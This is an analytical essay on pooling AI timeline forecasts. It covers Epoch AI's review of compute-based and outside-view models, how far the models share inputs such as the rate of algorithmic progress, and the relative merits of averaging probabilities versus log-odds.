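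The judgements have no comparable tail. Their medians lie between 2039 and 2060, and the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is at least 67% in all of them. Removing the three outside-view models and rescaling the other weights lowers the models' median to the early or middle 2050s, which accounts for at least three quarters of the 44-year gap.

The rest of the gap, about a decade, must have another source, since the judgements are earlier than even the inside-view models. Epoch AI infers that forecasters use information or reasoning that none of the models contains, but it could not tell whether they reject the models or accept them with different inputs. Samotsvety's explanation supports a mixture of both. Between its 2022 forecast and the update, the group spent time with the latest AI systems, watched people build new applications on them, and noted that Microsoft was in talks to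 invest billions more in OpenAI. Some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors, but the group as a whole had moved towards thinking about AI progress year by year. The information may be good, but most of Samotsvety's track record is on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Sevilla's post, asked how much weight to give each of the two pools, and noted that the mean of their medians is 2067. Averaging medians isn't the same as pooling the forecasts. An equal-weight linear pool of the two printed distributions gives 42% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, and reaches 50% around 2060. This pooled median is also doubtful, because several of the forecasters had read the models, so their judgements already reflect them.

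### Caveats and omissions

Epoch warns that the weights are a rough picture of how far its staff trusted each forecast, and that they don't necessarily reflect anyone's all-things-considered view. It also says that the models' pooled dates are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the averaging rule. Its other main caveat is that the forecasts define the target differently. Biological anchors dates TAI, the phase transitions essay dates a change in economic growth, and Sandberg's model dates a working copy of a brain. Samotsvety dated the first AI that can pass as human when judges are trying to expose it and compare it with very knowledgeable people who can consult experts. One commenter on the group's post noted that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that regulation or cost could keep an AI that passed the test from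 having much economic effect.

The review also omits evidence from financial markets. If investors expected an AI-driven boom soon, interest rates should already be higher, so some people take low rates as evidence that TAI will arrive late. Sevilla explained that turning rates into a full distribution over arrival dates requires assumptions about economic growth after TAI, and that as far as he knew nobody had done it.

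The review includes only the oldest compute model in current use, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in such models. Davidson published a draft of his takeoff model on 23 January 2023, six days after the review. Epoch updated the review later that month to include Samotsvety's new forecast, but did not add Davidson's model.

Adding the compute models published after the review would raise the pool's probabilities, though by less than their medians might suggest. If the Direct Approach took half of the weight of biological anchors, its original default of 70% by 2050 would raise the pooled probability for that year from 29% to about 35%. The increase would be smaller if the 70% came from one of the curves that Epoch rescaled to reach 100% by 2100. The outside-view models would still hold 47% of the weight, so the pool would reach 50% only once the inside-view models reached about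 80 to 90%.

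## Checking whether the models are independent

Adding the Direct Approach to a pool that already contains biological anchors improves the forecast only if it adds new information. If two models take an input from the same source, an error in that input moves both dates in the same direction, so agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

### Where each model got its inputs

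Cotra put most of her effort into the compute requirement and, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, spent relatively little time on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. Davidson reused her compute requirement, so his model is not an independent check on it.

The comparison should include a fifth model, the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and then AI research. As they explain in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they estimate how much effective compute full automation would take by extrapolating the trend in METR's results, rather than basing the estimate on the brain. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, AI systems can complete.

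| Model | Compute requirement | Algorithmic progress | Hardware prices | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Six comparisons with biology | Mainly one study of image classifiers, with a slower rate | Cotra's forecast | Cotra's forecast |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Language-model scaling law and staff polls | Epoch's rate for image models, times a factor from a staff poll | Epoch's projection for top chips, plus polled gains from specialisation | Epoch's cost trend, up to a maximum share of world output |
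| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Same distribution as biological anchors | Growth model of software research | Growth model of hardware research | Growth model, with faster investment once AI looks valuable |
| GATE (2025) | User's choice; default follows biological anchors | Growth model of software research | Growth model of hardware research | Investment decisions in the simulated economy |
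| AI Futures Model (2025) | Extrapolation of METR's results | Simulated research by people and AI | Part of a projection of the leading developer's computing power | Part of the same projection |

The five models set the requirement in only three ways, because Davidson's model and GATE both follow Cotra's. The entry for GATE's default comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group.

The forecasts seem to vary more in how they project hardware and software progress. Davidson's model and, according to Epoch AI, GATE calculate both from research effort, whereas Cotra extrapolated a trend. But a growth model's results still depend on the initial rate of progress. When discussing current progress, Davidson cited OpenAI's estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result in image classification halves every 16 months, Epoch's estimate of 10 months for the same quantity, and Epoch's estimate that computing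 power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. The OpenAI estimate comes from the study that Cotra had relied on.

The Direct Approach takes nothing directly from Cotra. Epoch AI built it from its own earlier work on chips, training costs and image models, and filled the gaps with polls of its staff. The result can depend heavily on how the team interprets its own data. Until October 2023, Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the very largest runs. It then switched to the trend for all significant runs in its dataset, which gave 146% to 246%. This change probably accounted for most of the revision that preceded today's default median of 2029.

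Epoch also wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson's model, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Some of the same people commented on several models. Davidson thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the Direct Approach, and Kokotajlo commented on a draft of the Direct Approach's forecasting model. The modellers had probably heard the same arguments about which numbers were reasonable, though this doesn't mean that they copied numbers from one another.

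### How much several related models are worth

Suppose that n models each estimate a date, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the models' average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m unrelated models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated models that would be just as informative:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

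Four models with ρ = 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent models. With ρ = 0.5 they count as 1.6, and with ρ = 0.2 as 2.5. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. Ten models with ρ = 0.8 still count as about 1.2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25 here. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler analysed this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and showed how severely positive dependence reduces the value of consulting another source.

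The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure ρ for these models, because TAI hasn't arrived and their errors are unknown. But suppose the shared forecast of effective compute typically puts every model's date off by ten years, and each model also has an independent error of typically five years. The shared error then accounts for 100/(100 + 25) of the variance, which is 0.8. A single model is typically off by about 11 years, and the average of four is still off by about 10. If the four models' errors were unrelated, their average would typically be off by less than 6 years.

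Ignoring dependence also makes people overconfident. Someone who starts at even odds and reads four models that each give a 60% chance of TAI by some year might treat them as four independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying even odds by 1.5 four times gives a probability of 84%. If the four models provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, the same calculation gives about 62%.

A linear pool avoids this mistake, since averaging four identical curves returns the same curve. But every extra version of a compute model takes weight away from the rest of the pool. Someone who gives equal weight to biological anchors, Davidson's model, the Direct Approach and semi-informative priors has put 75% on the compute framework, perhaps without intending to.

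### The estimate of algorithmic progress

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten quotes her explanation of how she used it. Hernandez and Brown retrained six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an influential network. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Epoch AI's explainer of Cotra's model, *Grokking Bioanchors*, also gives the 44-fold figure, alongside a ten-billion-fold increase in computing power since 2010.

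Cotra lowered the measured rate to about 30% a year. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had been able to optimise directly for a simple image benchmark, but not for a transformative model, since none existed. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her only other source was a 2013 study of algorithms in six fields, which she used through a colleague's summary and which suggested that the compute needed halved every 13 to 36 months. She told readers that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some of them would adjust the rate upward instead.

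Epoch later estimated that algorithmic progress in frontier models is about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the gap between Cotra's slower rate and Epoch's comes from the image study and 30% from her adjustment. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet, but the most capable models still had a lot of room to improve.

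The Direct Approach contains a similar adjustment. It starts from Epoch's estimate for image models, about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplies the logarithm of that rate by a factor from a staff poll, to allow for faster or slower progress on transformative models. The factor's median in the published specification is about two thirds, which would lower the rate to about 1.8-fold. So two teams started from image models and guessed that more ambitious systems would improve more slowly, a kind of dependence that a list of data sources wouldn't reveal.

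### Expected and observed growth

Sources give two conflicting sets of figures for the overall error. Astral Codex Ten reports expected growth of 3.6-fold and observed growth of 10.7-fold, figures that come from John Crox, who checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data in 2025. In his own summary, though, Crox writes that the interactive version of Davidson's model assumed about 2.5-fold growth, while Epoch's data imply about 12-fold.

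The larger observed figure is based on a higher estimate of growth in physical computing power, four- to fivefold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts that growth at 3.6-fold, which is coincidentally the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. Both observed figures use Epoch's threefold estimate for algorithms.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Whose figure | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
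|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Crox, for the default settings of Davidson's model | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | Astral Codex Ten, for Cotra and Davidson | 22 |
| 8.3-fold | Arithmetic: the 3.6-fold row with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 |
| 10.7-fold | Astral Codex Ten, from Epoch's data | 12 |
| 12-fold | Crox, from Epoch's data | 11 |

The median requirement in biological anchors is twelve orders of magnitude more compute than was used to train GPT-3. The 8.3-fold row keeps the expected 2.8-fold growth in computing power but raises algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. That change alone accounts for more than eight of the ten years between the 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold rows. Some of the rest comes from developers training their largest AI models for longer, which the early forecasting models left out. Forecasting models that omit the same factor are dependent, just as they are when they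 use the same wrong number.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

With Crox's changes, Davidson's model puts full automation at around 2030 instead of 2040. The 2040 date comes from a single run with Davidson's best guesses. The published median is 2043, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, the median across many simulated runs in which AGI arrives before 2100.

Crox changed two inputs to reach 2030, though Astral Codex Ten attributes the move to Epoch's growth figures. Updating only the growth figures moves the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the compute requirement, from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, moves it to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028. His scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

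The growth figures alone therefore explain a shift of about six years. That is less than the ten years in the simple calculation, probably because Davidson's model already included a speed-up from automated research, which makes up for some of the slow start.

The new requirement relies much more on judgement. Crox guessed that companies could use the AI systems of late 2024 to automate about 2.5% of tasks in AI research, and he put those systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes and admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data.

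Crox expressed the training of current systems in effective FLOP by multiplying their physical compute by Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress, so the shared input affects his requirement too. An error in that rate would mostly cancel here. If the rate is too high, Crox has overstated both the current level and the required level by the same factor. The ratio between them stays the same, so the error affects only the forecast of future growth.

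### The corrected rate has critics too

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and Crox's rerun of Davidson's model relies on Epoch's estimate for language models, which is also in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) begins with three published figures that seem to confirm one another. Epoch found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. A third group found a threefold improvement a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

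According to the post, the three figures measure different things. The third is about the cost of running models, which has fallen mainly because developers train small models on the output of ever better large ones. Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of capacity its software uses drops from 60% to 40% before engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone could call that recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be adding the same gain again. Any model that multiplies algorithmic progress by growth in computing power can be affected by this double counting.

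The objection to Epoch's figure is that it counts some gains from scale as algorithmic progress. Around 2018, developers switched to a language model design called the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model. If they had only trained larger Transformers for the next seven years, Epoch's method would still have recorded algorithmic progress. The advantage of a better training recipe that developers adopted in 2022 also grows with model size. The post puts all other improvements to the core learning method at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

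Cotra and Davidson state their compute requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. The 2022 recipe brings developers closer to those requirements, but the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs doesn't, because the Transformer was already in use by 2020.

The 30% leaves out improvements in training data and in how efficiently software uses chips. A rough check in the same post includes both. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and a recent open project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The author admits having no experience training language models, and the division into factors is a guess. Even so, 1.9 lies between Cotra's 1.3 and Epoch's 3, and using 3 in every model would be risky. Crox allowed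 for critics of Epoch's method by cutting algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year in his most conservative scenario.

### Does agreement among the models count as confirmation?

The updated models give fairly similar dates. The Direct Approach has a median of 2029, and Davidson's model gives about 2030. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group gets 2034 from GATE's median settings, although Epoch doesn't present a date from GATE as its forecast. These results show several methods converging on the early 2030s only to the extent that the models are independent.

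The objection is that the dates are close together partly because the same organisation supplied the data. The earlier models by Cotra and Davidson both underestimated growth, so their medians after 2040 were not two separate reasons to doubt an earlier date. The models also share assumptions that new data on growth can't correct. Open Philanthropy lists some of them for Davidson's model, which represents software and computing power but not training data. If good data turn out to be the bottleneck, most of these models' dates will probably be too early, however closely they agree.

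The models still estimate the compute required for TAI in different ways. Brains, scaling laws and METR's measurements have little in common, so an error in one shouldn't appear in the others. But similar dates are weak evidence that the requirements are right, because faster growth brings the dates closer together even when the requirements differ just as much. If two models' requirements differ by a factor of 100,000, their dates are nine years apart at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than five years apart at 10.7-fold.

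Another reply is that a better measurement of a shared input, such as algorithmic progress, would let modellers correct every forecast at once. By contrast, an error in the Direct Approach's slowdown factor would remain until someone studied how well people detect machine-written text. This is a good reason to keep the models and repair them, but it doesn't make their agreement stronger evidence.

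Better confirmation would come from a method that uses neither a compute requirement nor a rate of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group mentions one, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. These figures also come from Epoch, but a mistake about algorithms wouldn't affect them. The extrapolation is very crude, though, and revenue pays for computing power, so a slump in AI investment would disrupt both methods. Personal forecasts may not be independent either, because many forecasters have read the models.

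### Working with dependent models

A framework should not gain influence just because more people have built versions of it. A simple precaution is to assign weights to families of models, then divide each family's weight among its members. For example, the probability of TAI by 2050 is 47% in biological anchors, 85% in the Direct Approach on its current inputs and 11% in semi-informative priors. Weighting the three equally gives 48%. If the two compute models share half the weight and semi-informative priors gets the other half, the result is 38.5%. The dependence formula gives a result in between. With ρ = 0.8, it counts the two compute models as 1.1 models against one for semi-informative priors, and the pooled probability is about 40%. None of these weights account for how plausible each model is.

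Which models are related depends on the input. Biological anchors and Davidson's model have related estimates of the compute requirement, but the Direct Approach's estimate is separate. All three have closely related estimates of growth in effective compute.

Pooling the models' inputs before calculating any dates can give a better forecast than averaging the dates. Suppose two models both start from 10^23 FLOP in 2020. One combines a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 3.6-fold growth a year and reaches TAI in 2042. The other combines 10^30 FLOP with 10.7-fold growth and reaches it in 2027. The average of the two dates is 2034. But the models disagree about both the requirement and the growth rate, and the evidence about growth is far better now than it was in 2020. If both models use 10.7-fold growth, the dates are 2032 and 2027, and the average is 2029. Averaging the original dates gives the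 outdated growth rate half the weight. The 2022 forecasting tournament also asked people outside Epoch about some of the inputs, so there is more than one source for them.

Pooling the compute requirements means converting them to a common unit, and that conversion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson count FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while Epoch's Direct Approach counts them with 2023 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, one FLOP with 2023 algorithms is equivalent to 27 with 2020 algorithms. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, one is equivalent to only about 2.

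Since nobody knows that rate, it makes sense to vary it in all the models together. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised biological anchors for using single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of ranges, which made the forecast too narrow. The table shows what happens when algorithmic progress varies and computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, again from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

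| Algorithmic progress per year | Requirement of 10^30 | Requirement of 10^32 | Requirement of 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2030 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 1.9-fold | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 3-fold | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |

A linear pool gives the same result whether the models share one draw of the rate of progress or each draw their own, because it uses only each model's own curve. A shared draw matters when averaging dates or estimating how wrong the whole set could be. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.3-fold delays every date in the table, by three years for the lowest requirement and six for the highest, so the average moves later too, with no unchanged forecast to limit the shift.

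## Choosing how to average: probabilities or log-odds

A forecaster who has corrected the models' shared inputs still has several arrival distributions and needs a rule for merging them. The two main candidates are the linear pool, which averages probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds. Suppose forecast i gives TAI a probability pᵢ of arriving by some year and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Then:

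linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

odds of the logarithmic pool = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

The odds are p/(1 − p), and dividing the pooled odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability.

With equal weights, the linear pool of a 10% forecast and a 50% forecast is 30%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1, which have a geometric mean of 1/3, so the logarithmic pool is 25%. This is closer to the lower forecast because 10% is much further from even odds than 50%.

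Each rule suits a different way of scoring forecasts. Eric Neyman, who has co-written a paper on the subject, explained this with the same two numbers. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who picks one of the two forecasts at random has an expected score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting 30% scores 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 either way, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is 25%. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

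### Both rules on Epoch's forecasts

The table applies both rules to the probabilities and weights that Epoch AI published for its five models and five judgements.

| Pool | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, logarithmic | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgements, linear | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Judgements, logarithmic | 24% | 57% | 88% |

The models' two pools differ by five points in 2050 because all five probabilities are then below 50%, and the logarithmic pool gives more influence to the lowest ones. The pools later agree again because Epoch's five models behave almost like two equally weighted forecasts. Biological anchors has half the weight, and the three outside-view models have 47%. When two forecasts have equal weight, both pools always reach 50% in the same year. The logarithmic pool is at 50% when the two odds multiply to 1, which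 happens exactly when the two probabilities add up to 100%, so their plain average is also 50%.

The median here is in the late 2090s whether we average probabilities or log-odds, so Epoch's warning that the averaging rule matters even more than the weights doesn't hold for the median.

The choice matters more for early dates with a newer set of models. Biological anchors gives an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, the Direct Approach gives 57% on its current inputs, and semi-informative priors gives 6%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 24% and averaging the log-odds gives 16%.

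### Averaging the dates instead

An average of the years in which the models reach 50% can depend heavily on a single very late median. Epoch could give only "after 2100" for two of the outside-view models and "after 3000" for the insights model. Even with the lowest possible values for these three, the weighted average is 2102. If the insights model's median were 30,000 instead of 3000, the average would be 810 years later, although that model has only 3% of the weight. Its probability of TAI by 2100 could still be 15%, and neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool would change for this century.

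A model that gives more than a 50% chance that TAI never arrives has no median, so there is nothing to average.

Averaging dates can be the right method when a decision depends on how long something will last. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of an institution whose annual chance of failure is 10% according to one expert and 0.1% according to another. The expected lifespans are 10 years and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the two annual probabilities gives 5.05%, which implies a lifespan of only about 20 years. Ord preferred the 505 for a decision whose value grows in proportion to the lifespan. Hardly any decision about AI has that form, since a plan for this century is the same whether TAI arrives in the year 3000 or 30,000.

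A median of the forecasts resists outliers, and Metaculus uses it for its community forecast, but it works badly for five models with these weights. For 2050, the four models with probabilities of 25% or less together have exactly half the weight, and biological anchors, at 47%, has the other half. Any number from 25% to 47% is therefore a weighted median, and a tiny change in the weights would move the median to one end of that range.

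### Updating before or after pooling

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is a property called external Bayesianity. If all the forecasters agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, updating each forecast before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast.

Evidence that is three times as likely if TAI is coming as if it isn't would triple each forecaster's odds under Bayes' rule, moving the earlier forecasts of 10% and 50% to 25% and 75%. The logarithmic pool of the updated forecasts is 50%, and updating the earlier logarithmic pool of 25% gives the same result. The linear pool of the updated forecasts is also 50%, but updating the earlier linear pool of 30% gives 56%.

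Alex Mennen, who argues for averaging probabilities in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, thinks that a pool with fixed weights shouldn't have this property. Evidence that favours TAI is also evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose the new evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if TAI is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 10% gave it a 24% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 50% gave it a 40% chance. Their weights should therefore change from 50:50 to 37.5:62.5. With the new weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 56%, which is also the result of updating the old pool. So the linear pool handles evidence consistently if the weights change along with the forecasts.

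Mennen's correction makes sense when one of the forecasters is using the right model and nobody knows which. Epoch's weights should have changed in the way it describes since 2023, as effective compute grew faster than expected. External Bayesianity matters less for these models because the same evidence counts for more in some than in others. A jump in spending on chips brings the biological anchors date forward but leaves the insights model's date unchanged, since that model counts only discoveries.

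### Years, periods and whole curves

Averaging probabilities (the linear pool) gives consistent answers to related questions, but averaging log-odds (the logarithmic pool) often doesn't. In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The logarithmic pool gives every event about 32.5%, so the three add up to about 97%. Rescaling them to a third each fixes the total, but then the first event's probability depends on whether the other two were also forecast. The linear pool gives each event a third without rescaling.

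The same thing happens with arrival dates. The table shows biological anchors and semi-informative priors pooled with equal weights. The fourth column is the result of pooling the odds for 2050 and for 2100 separately, then subtracting to get the probability of arrival between those dates. The last column is the geometric mean of the two forecasts' probabilities for each of the three periods, rescaled to add up to 100%.

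| Period | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Linear | Logarithmic, each date | Logarithmic, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 47% | 11% | 29% | 24.9% | 27.9% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 31% | 9% | 20% | 23.6% | 20.5% |
| After 2100 or never | 22% | 80% | 51% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Someone who asked only about arrival between 2050 and 2100, and pooled the odds of 31% and 9%, would get a third answer, 17%, whereas the linear pool gives 20% however the question is asked.

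Statisticians call this kind of consistency marginalisation. A pooling method has it if reducing the forecasts to a coarser question and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first. The linear pool has it because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the forecasters gave to that event (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020, *Support for Geometric Pooling*). Calculating a geometric pool requires a fixed list of possible outcomes. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that marginalisation is a flawed requirement, and Sevilla, who co-wrote Epoch's review, takes a similar view. Reducing each forecast to one number before pooling discards information about its shape.

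For arrival dates, each year can be a separate outcome, and the geometric mean then applies to the forecasts' densities, meaning the probability each assigns to each year. This can give a very different curve from pooling the odds that TAI has arrived by each year. Suppose one forecaster gives TAI a 5% chance each year if it hasn't arrived yet, and another gives it 0.5%. Their medians are 14 and 138 years away. Pooling the odds gives a median 35 years away, as does the linear pool, while pooling the densities gives 25 years.

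The gap comes from the long tail. The 5% forecaster thinks an arrival more than a century away is almost impossible, and the density pool multiplies those tiny probabilities into the result. The 0.5% forecaster considers every year about equally unlikely, so that forecast rules out none of the early years and has less effect on the pool. Epoch AI describes its rule for judgements as the "continuous version of the geometric mean of odds", which could mean either method, but pooling the odds for each year reproduces its published figures to within a percentage point. Published logarithmic pools of timelines should state which version they use, since the choice moves the median here by ten years.

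### How much a tiny probability should count

A single forecast of exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other forecasts are and however small its weight. Very small probabilities can also lower the pool substantially. Epoch's insights model gives TAI an 8% chance by 2050 and has a weight of 0.03. If it gave one in a million instead, the logarithmic pool of the five models would fall from 24% to 18%, and at one in a trillion it would fall to 13%. The linear pool would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point in both cases.

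Sevilla considers this sensitivity an advantage of the logarithmic pool. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 0.01%, although the insider would need much stronger evidence to go that low. The logarithmic pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

Ord objects that the logarithmic pool can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone must choose between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500, and one expert puts the chance of winning at 10% while another puts it at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if the probabilities are averaged, which makes it the better choice, but only about 5 under the logarithmic pool, which makes it the worse one. If the second expert instead said one in a billion and the prize were 500,000, the gamble would still be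 worth only about 5 under the logarithmic pool. Ord finds this crazy, since one of the two experts thinks there is a 10% chance of winning half a million.

A commenter replied that well-calibrated experts would almost never disagree so widely. If a trusted expert says one in a billion, they probably have decisive evidence, like someone who has already seen how a coin landed. Ord answered that scientific experts often do give such numbers, because they calculate 10^−12 from a model and report it as the probability without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. His description fits timeline models. The low probabilities in the insights model come from its assumption that discoveries arrive at a steady pace, and nobody has inside knowledge that TAI is far away.

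Mennen adds that log-odds have no limits, so a single unreliable source can shift their average by any amount. Its effect on an average of probabilities is limited because probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

### When models exclude each other

Sevilla recommends using the logarithmic pool by default, and the linear pool for models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive. In one of Sevilla's examples, a forecast first assumes that TAI will come from systems like today's language models, then assumes that it will come from emulated brains. Epoch's review followed this recommendation, with each weight representing the probability that a model's assumptions are true.

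That reading of the weights works only if the sets of assumptions are mutually exclusive and one of them is true. Epoch's five models don't clearly meet either condition.

Semi-informative priors and biological anchors can both be right, because the prior leaves room for later evidence. Someone who accepted both would treat 11% as the chance of TAI by 2050 before looking at the evidence about compute, not as the chance given the assumptions of semi-informative priors. The two models are rivals only if the 28% weight is the chance that the compute evidence is worthless and a forecaster must rely on the prior. Epoch's staff were instead judging each model's accuracy.

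It is also quite possible that none of the five models is accurate. Epoch rescaled each person's answers to add up to 100%, which gives this possibility no weight. Suppose the chance that all five are badly wrong is 20%. The linear pool's forecast for 2050 then gets 80% of the weight and contributes 23 percentage points. The total could be anything from 23% to 43%, depending on the forecast for the remaining 20%. If a forecaster uses the 57% from Epoch's judgements for that 20%, the total is 34%.

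Vasco Grilo, the commenter who had asked how to weigh the models against the judgements, asked Sevilla how to decide which rule applies, since models can be more or less mutually exclusive and a person's judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla speculated that the choice depends mainly on how much the forecasters' information differs. He suggested using the linear pool for models that divide the possibilities neatly among themselves, and the logarithmic pool for forecasts that mix information from independent sources in ways nobody can separate.

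This reply doesn't make it very clear which rule suits Epoch's forecasts either. Biological anchors, semi-informative priors, the insights model and phase transitions all draw on different facts, which is a reason to average their log-odds. That reason applies less to the judgements, which mostly reflect the same public evidence. But they are so close together that the two rules differ by at most three percentage points, and most of that gap comes from Cotra's 97% by 2100.

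The rule works better within the family of compute models. If the compute requirement is 10^35 FLOP in one model and 10^30 in another, they can't both be right, so we can weight each model's probability by how likely its requirement is, and the resulting average has a clear meaning.

### The argument from shared evidence

Philosophers have also looked for a reason to prefer one pool by asking how a person should respond to someone else's opinion. The Bayesian answer, sometimes called supra-Bayesianism, is to update on the opinion as evidence. This requires a prior over everything the other person might say, which few people have, so a pool that gives the same result without one is attractive.

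Baccelli and Stewart prove that the geometric pool can do this. In their setup, forecasters start with the same prior. Each learns something true that rules out some possible states of the world, updates, and announces the resulting probabilities. The geometric pool of those probabilities is exactly what one person with the same prior would believe after learning everything the forecasters learned. Linear pools don't give this result except in trivial cases.

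Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate the difference with two coin tosses. Two people both start with a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 each for heads-tails and tails-heads. One sees that the first toss landed heads, and the other sees that the second landed tails. Together they know that the result is heads-tails. The first person now gives two heads 2/3 and heads-tails 1/3, and the second gives heads-tails 1/3 and two tails 2/3. Only heads-tails has a positive probability for both, so the geometric pool gives it 100%. The linear pool gives 1/3 each to heads-tails, two heads and two tails, even though the second person has ruled out two heads.

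Each person assigns zero probability to exactly the states they have observed to be false, so multiplying the forecasts removes every state that anyone has ruled out. Because the weights add up to 1, the remaining states keep their original proportions. Baccelli and Stewart argue that this veto, usually seen as the geometric pool's worst defect, is the reason it succeeds here.

Pettigrew and Weisberg raise several objections to treating this as support for the geometric pool. Other rules pass the same test, including one that uses harmonic means. If the two people had different priors, the geometric pool also blends the priors, which may not suit someone who wanted only the other person's evidence. And a person who announces a probability for every possible sequence has already revealed what they saw, so it would be easier to ask them what it was.

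The theorem doesn't apply well to timelines. The people who built the models have mostly seen the same public facts but interpret them differently. Baccelli and Stewart themselves cite the economist Robert Aumann's view that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not when the differences come from their priors. A timeline model's low probability for 2050 comes largely from its builders' priors.

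Pettigrew and Weisberg give another example, closer to forecasting. Two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling their opinions about the bias linearly gives two peaks, near 70% and near 30%, whereas someone who saw all 200 tosses would have a single peak at 50%. The geometric pool also has a single peak at 50%, but it is too wide, as if there had been only 100 tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg call the overall record of geometric pooling "a mixed bag".

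The main disagreement is whether arrival dates resemble the coin. If biological anchors and semi-informative priors are two noisy measurements of one quantity, the truth probably lies between their estimates, and a curve with one peak in the middle describes it better. The linear pool is the better choice if one method is badly mistaken, because the truth then probably lies near the other method's estimate and the linear pool keeps both peaks.

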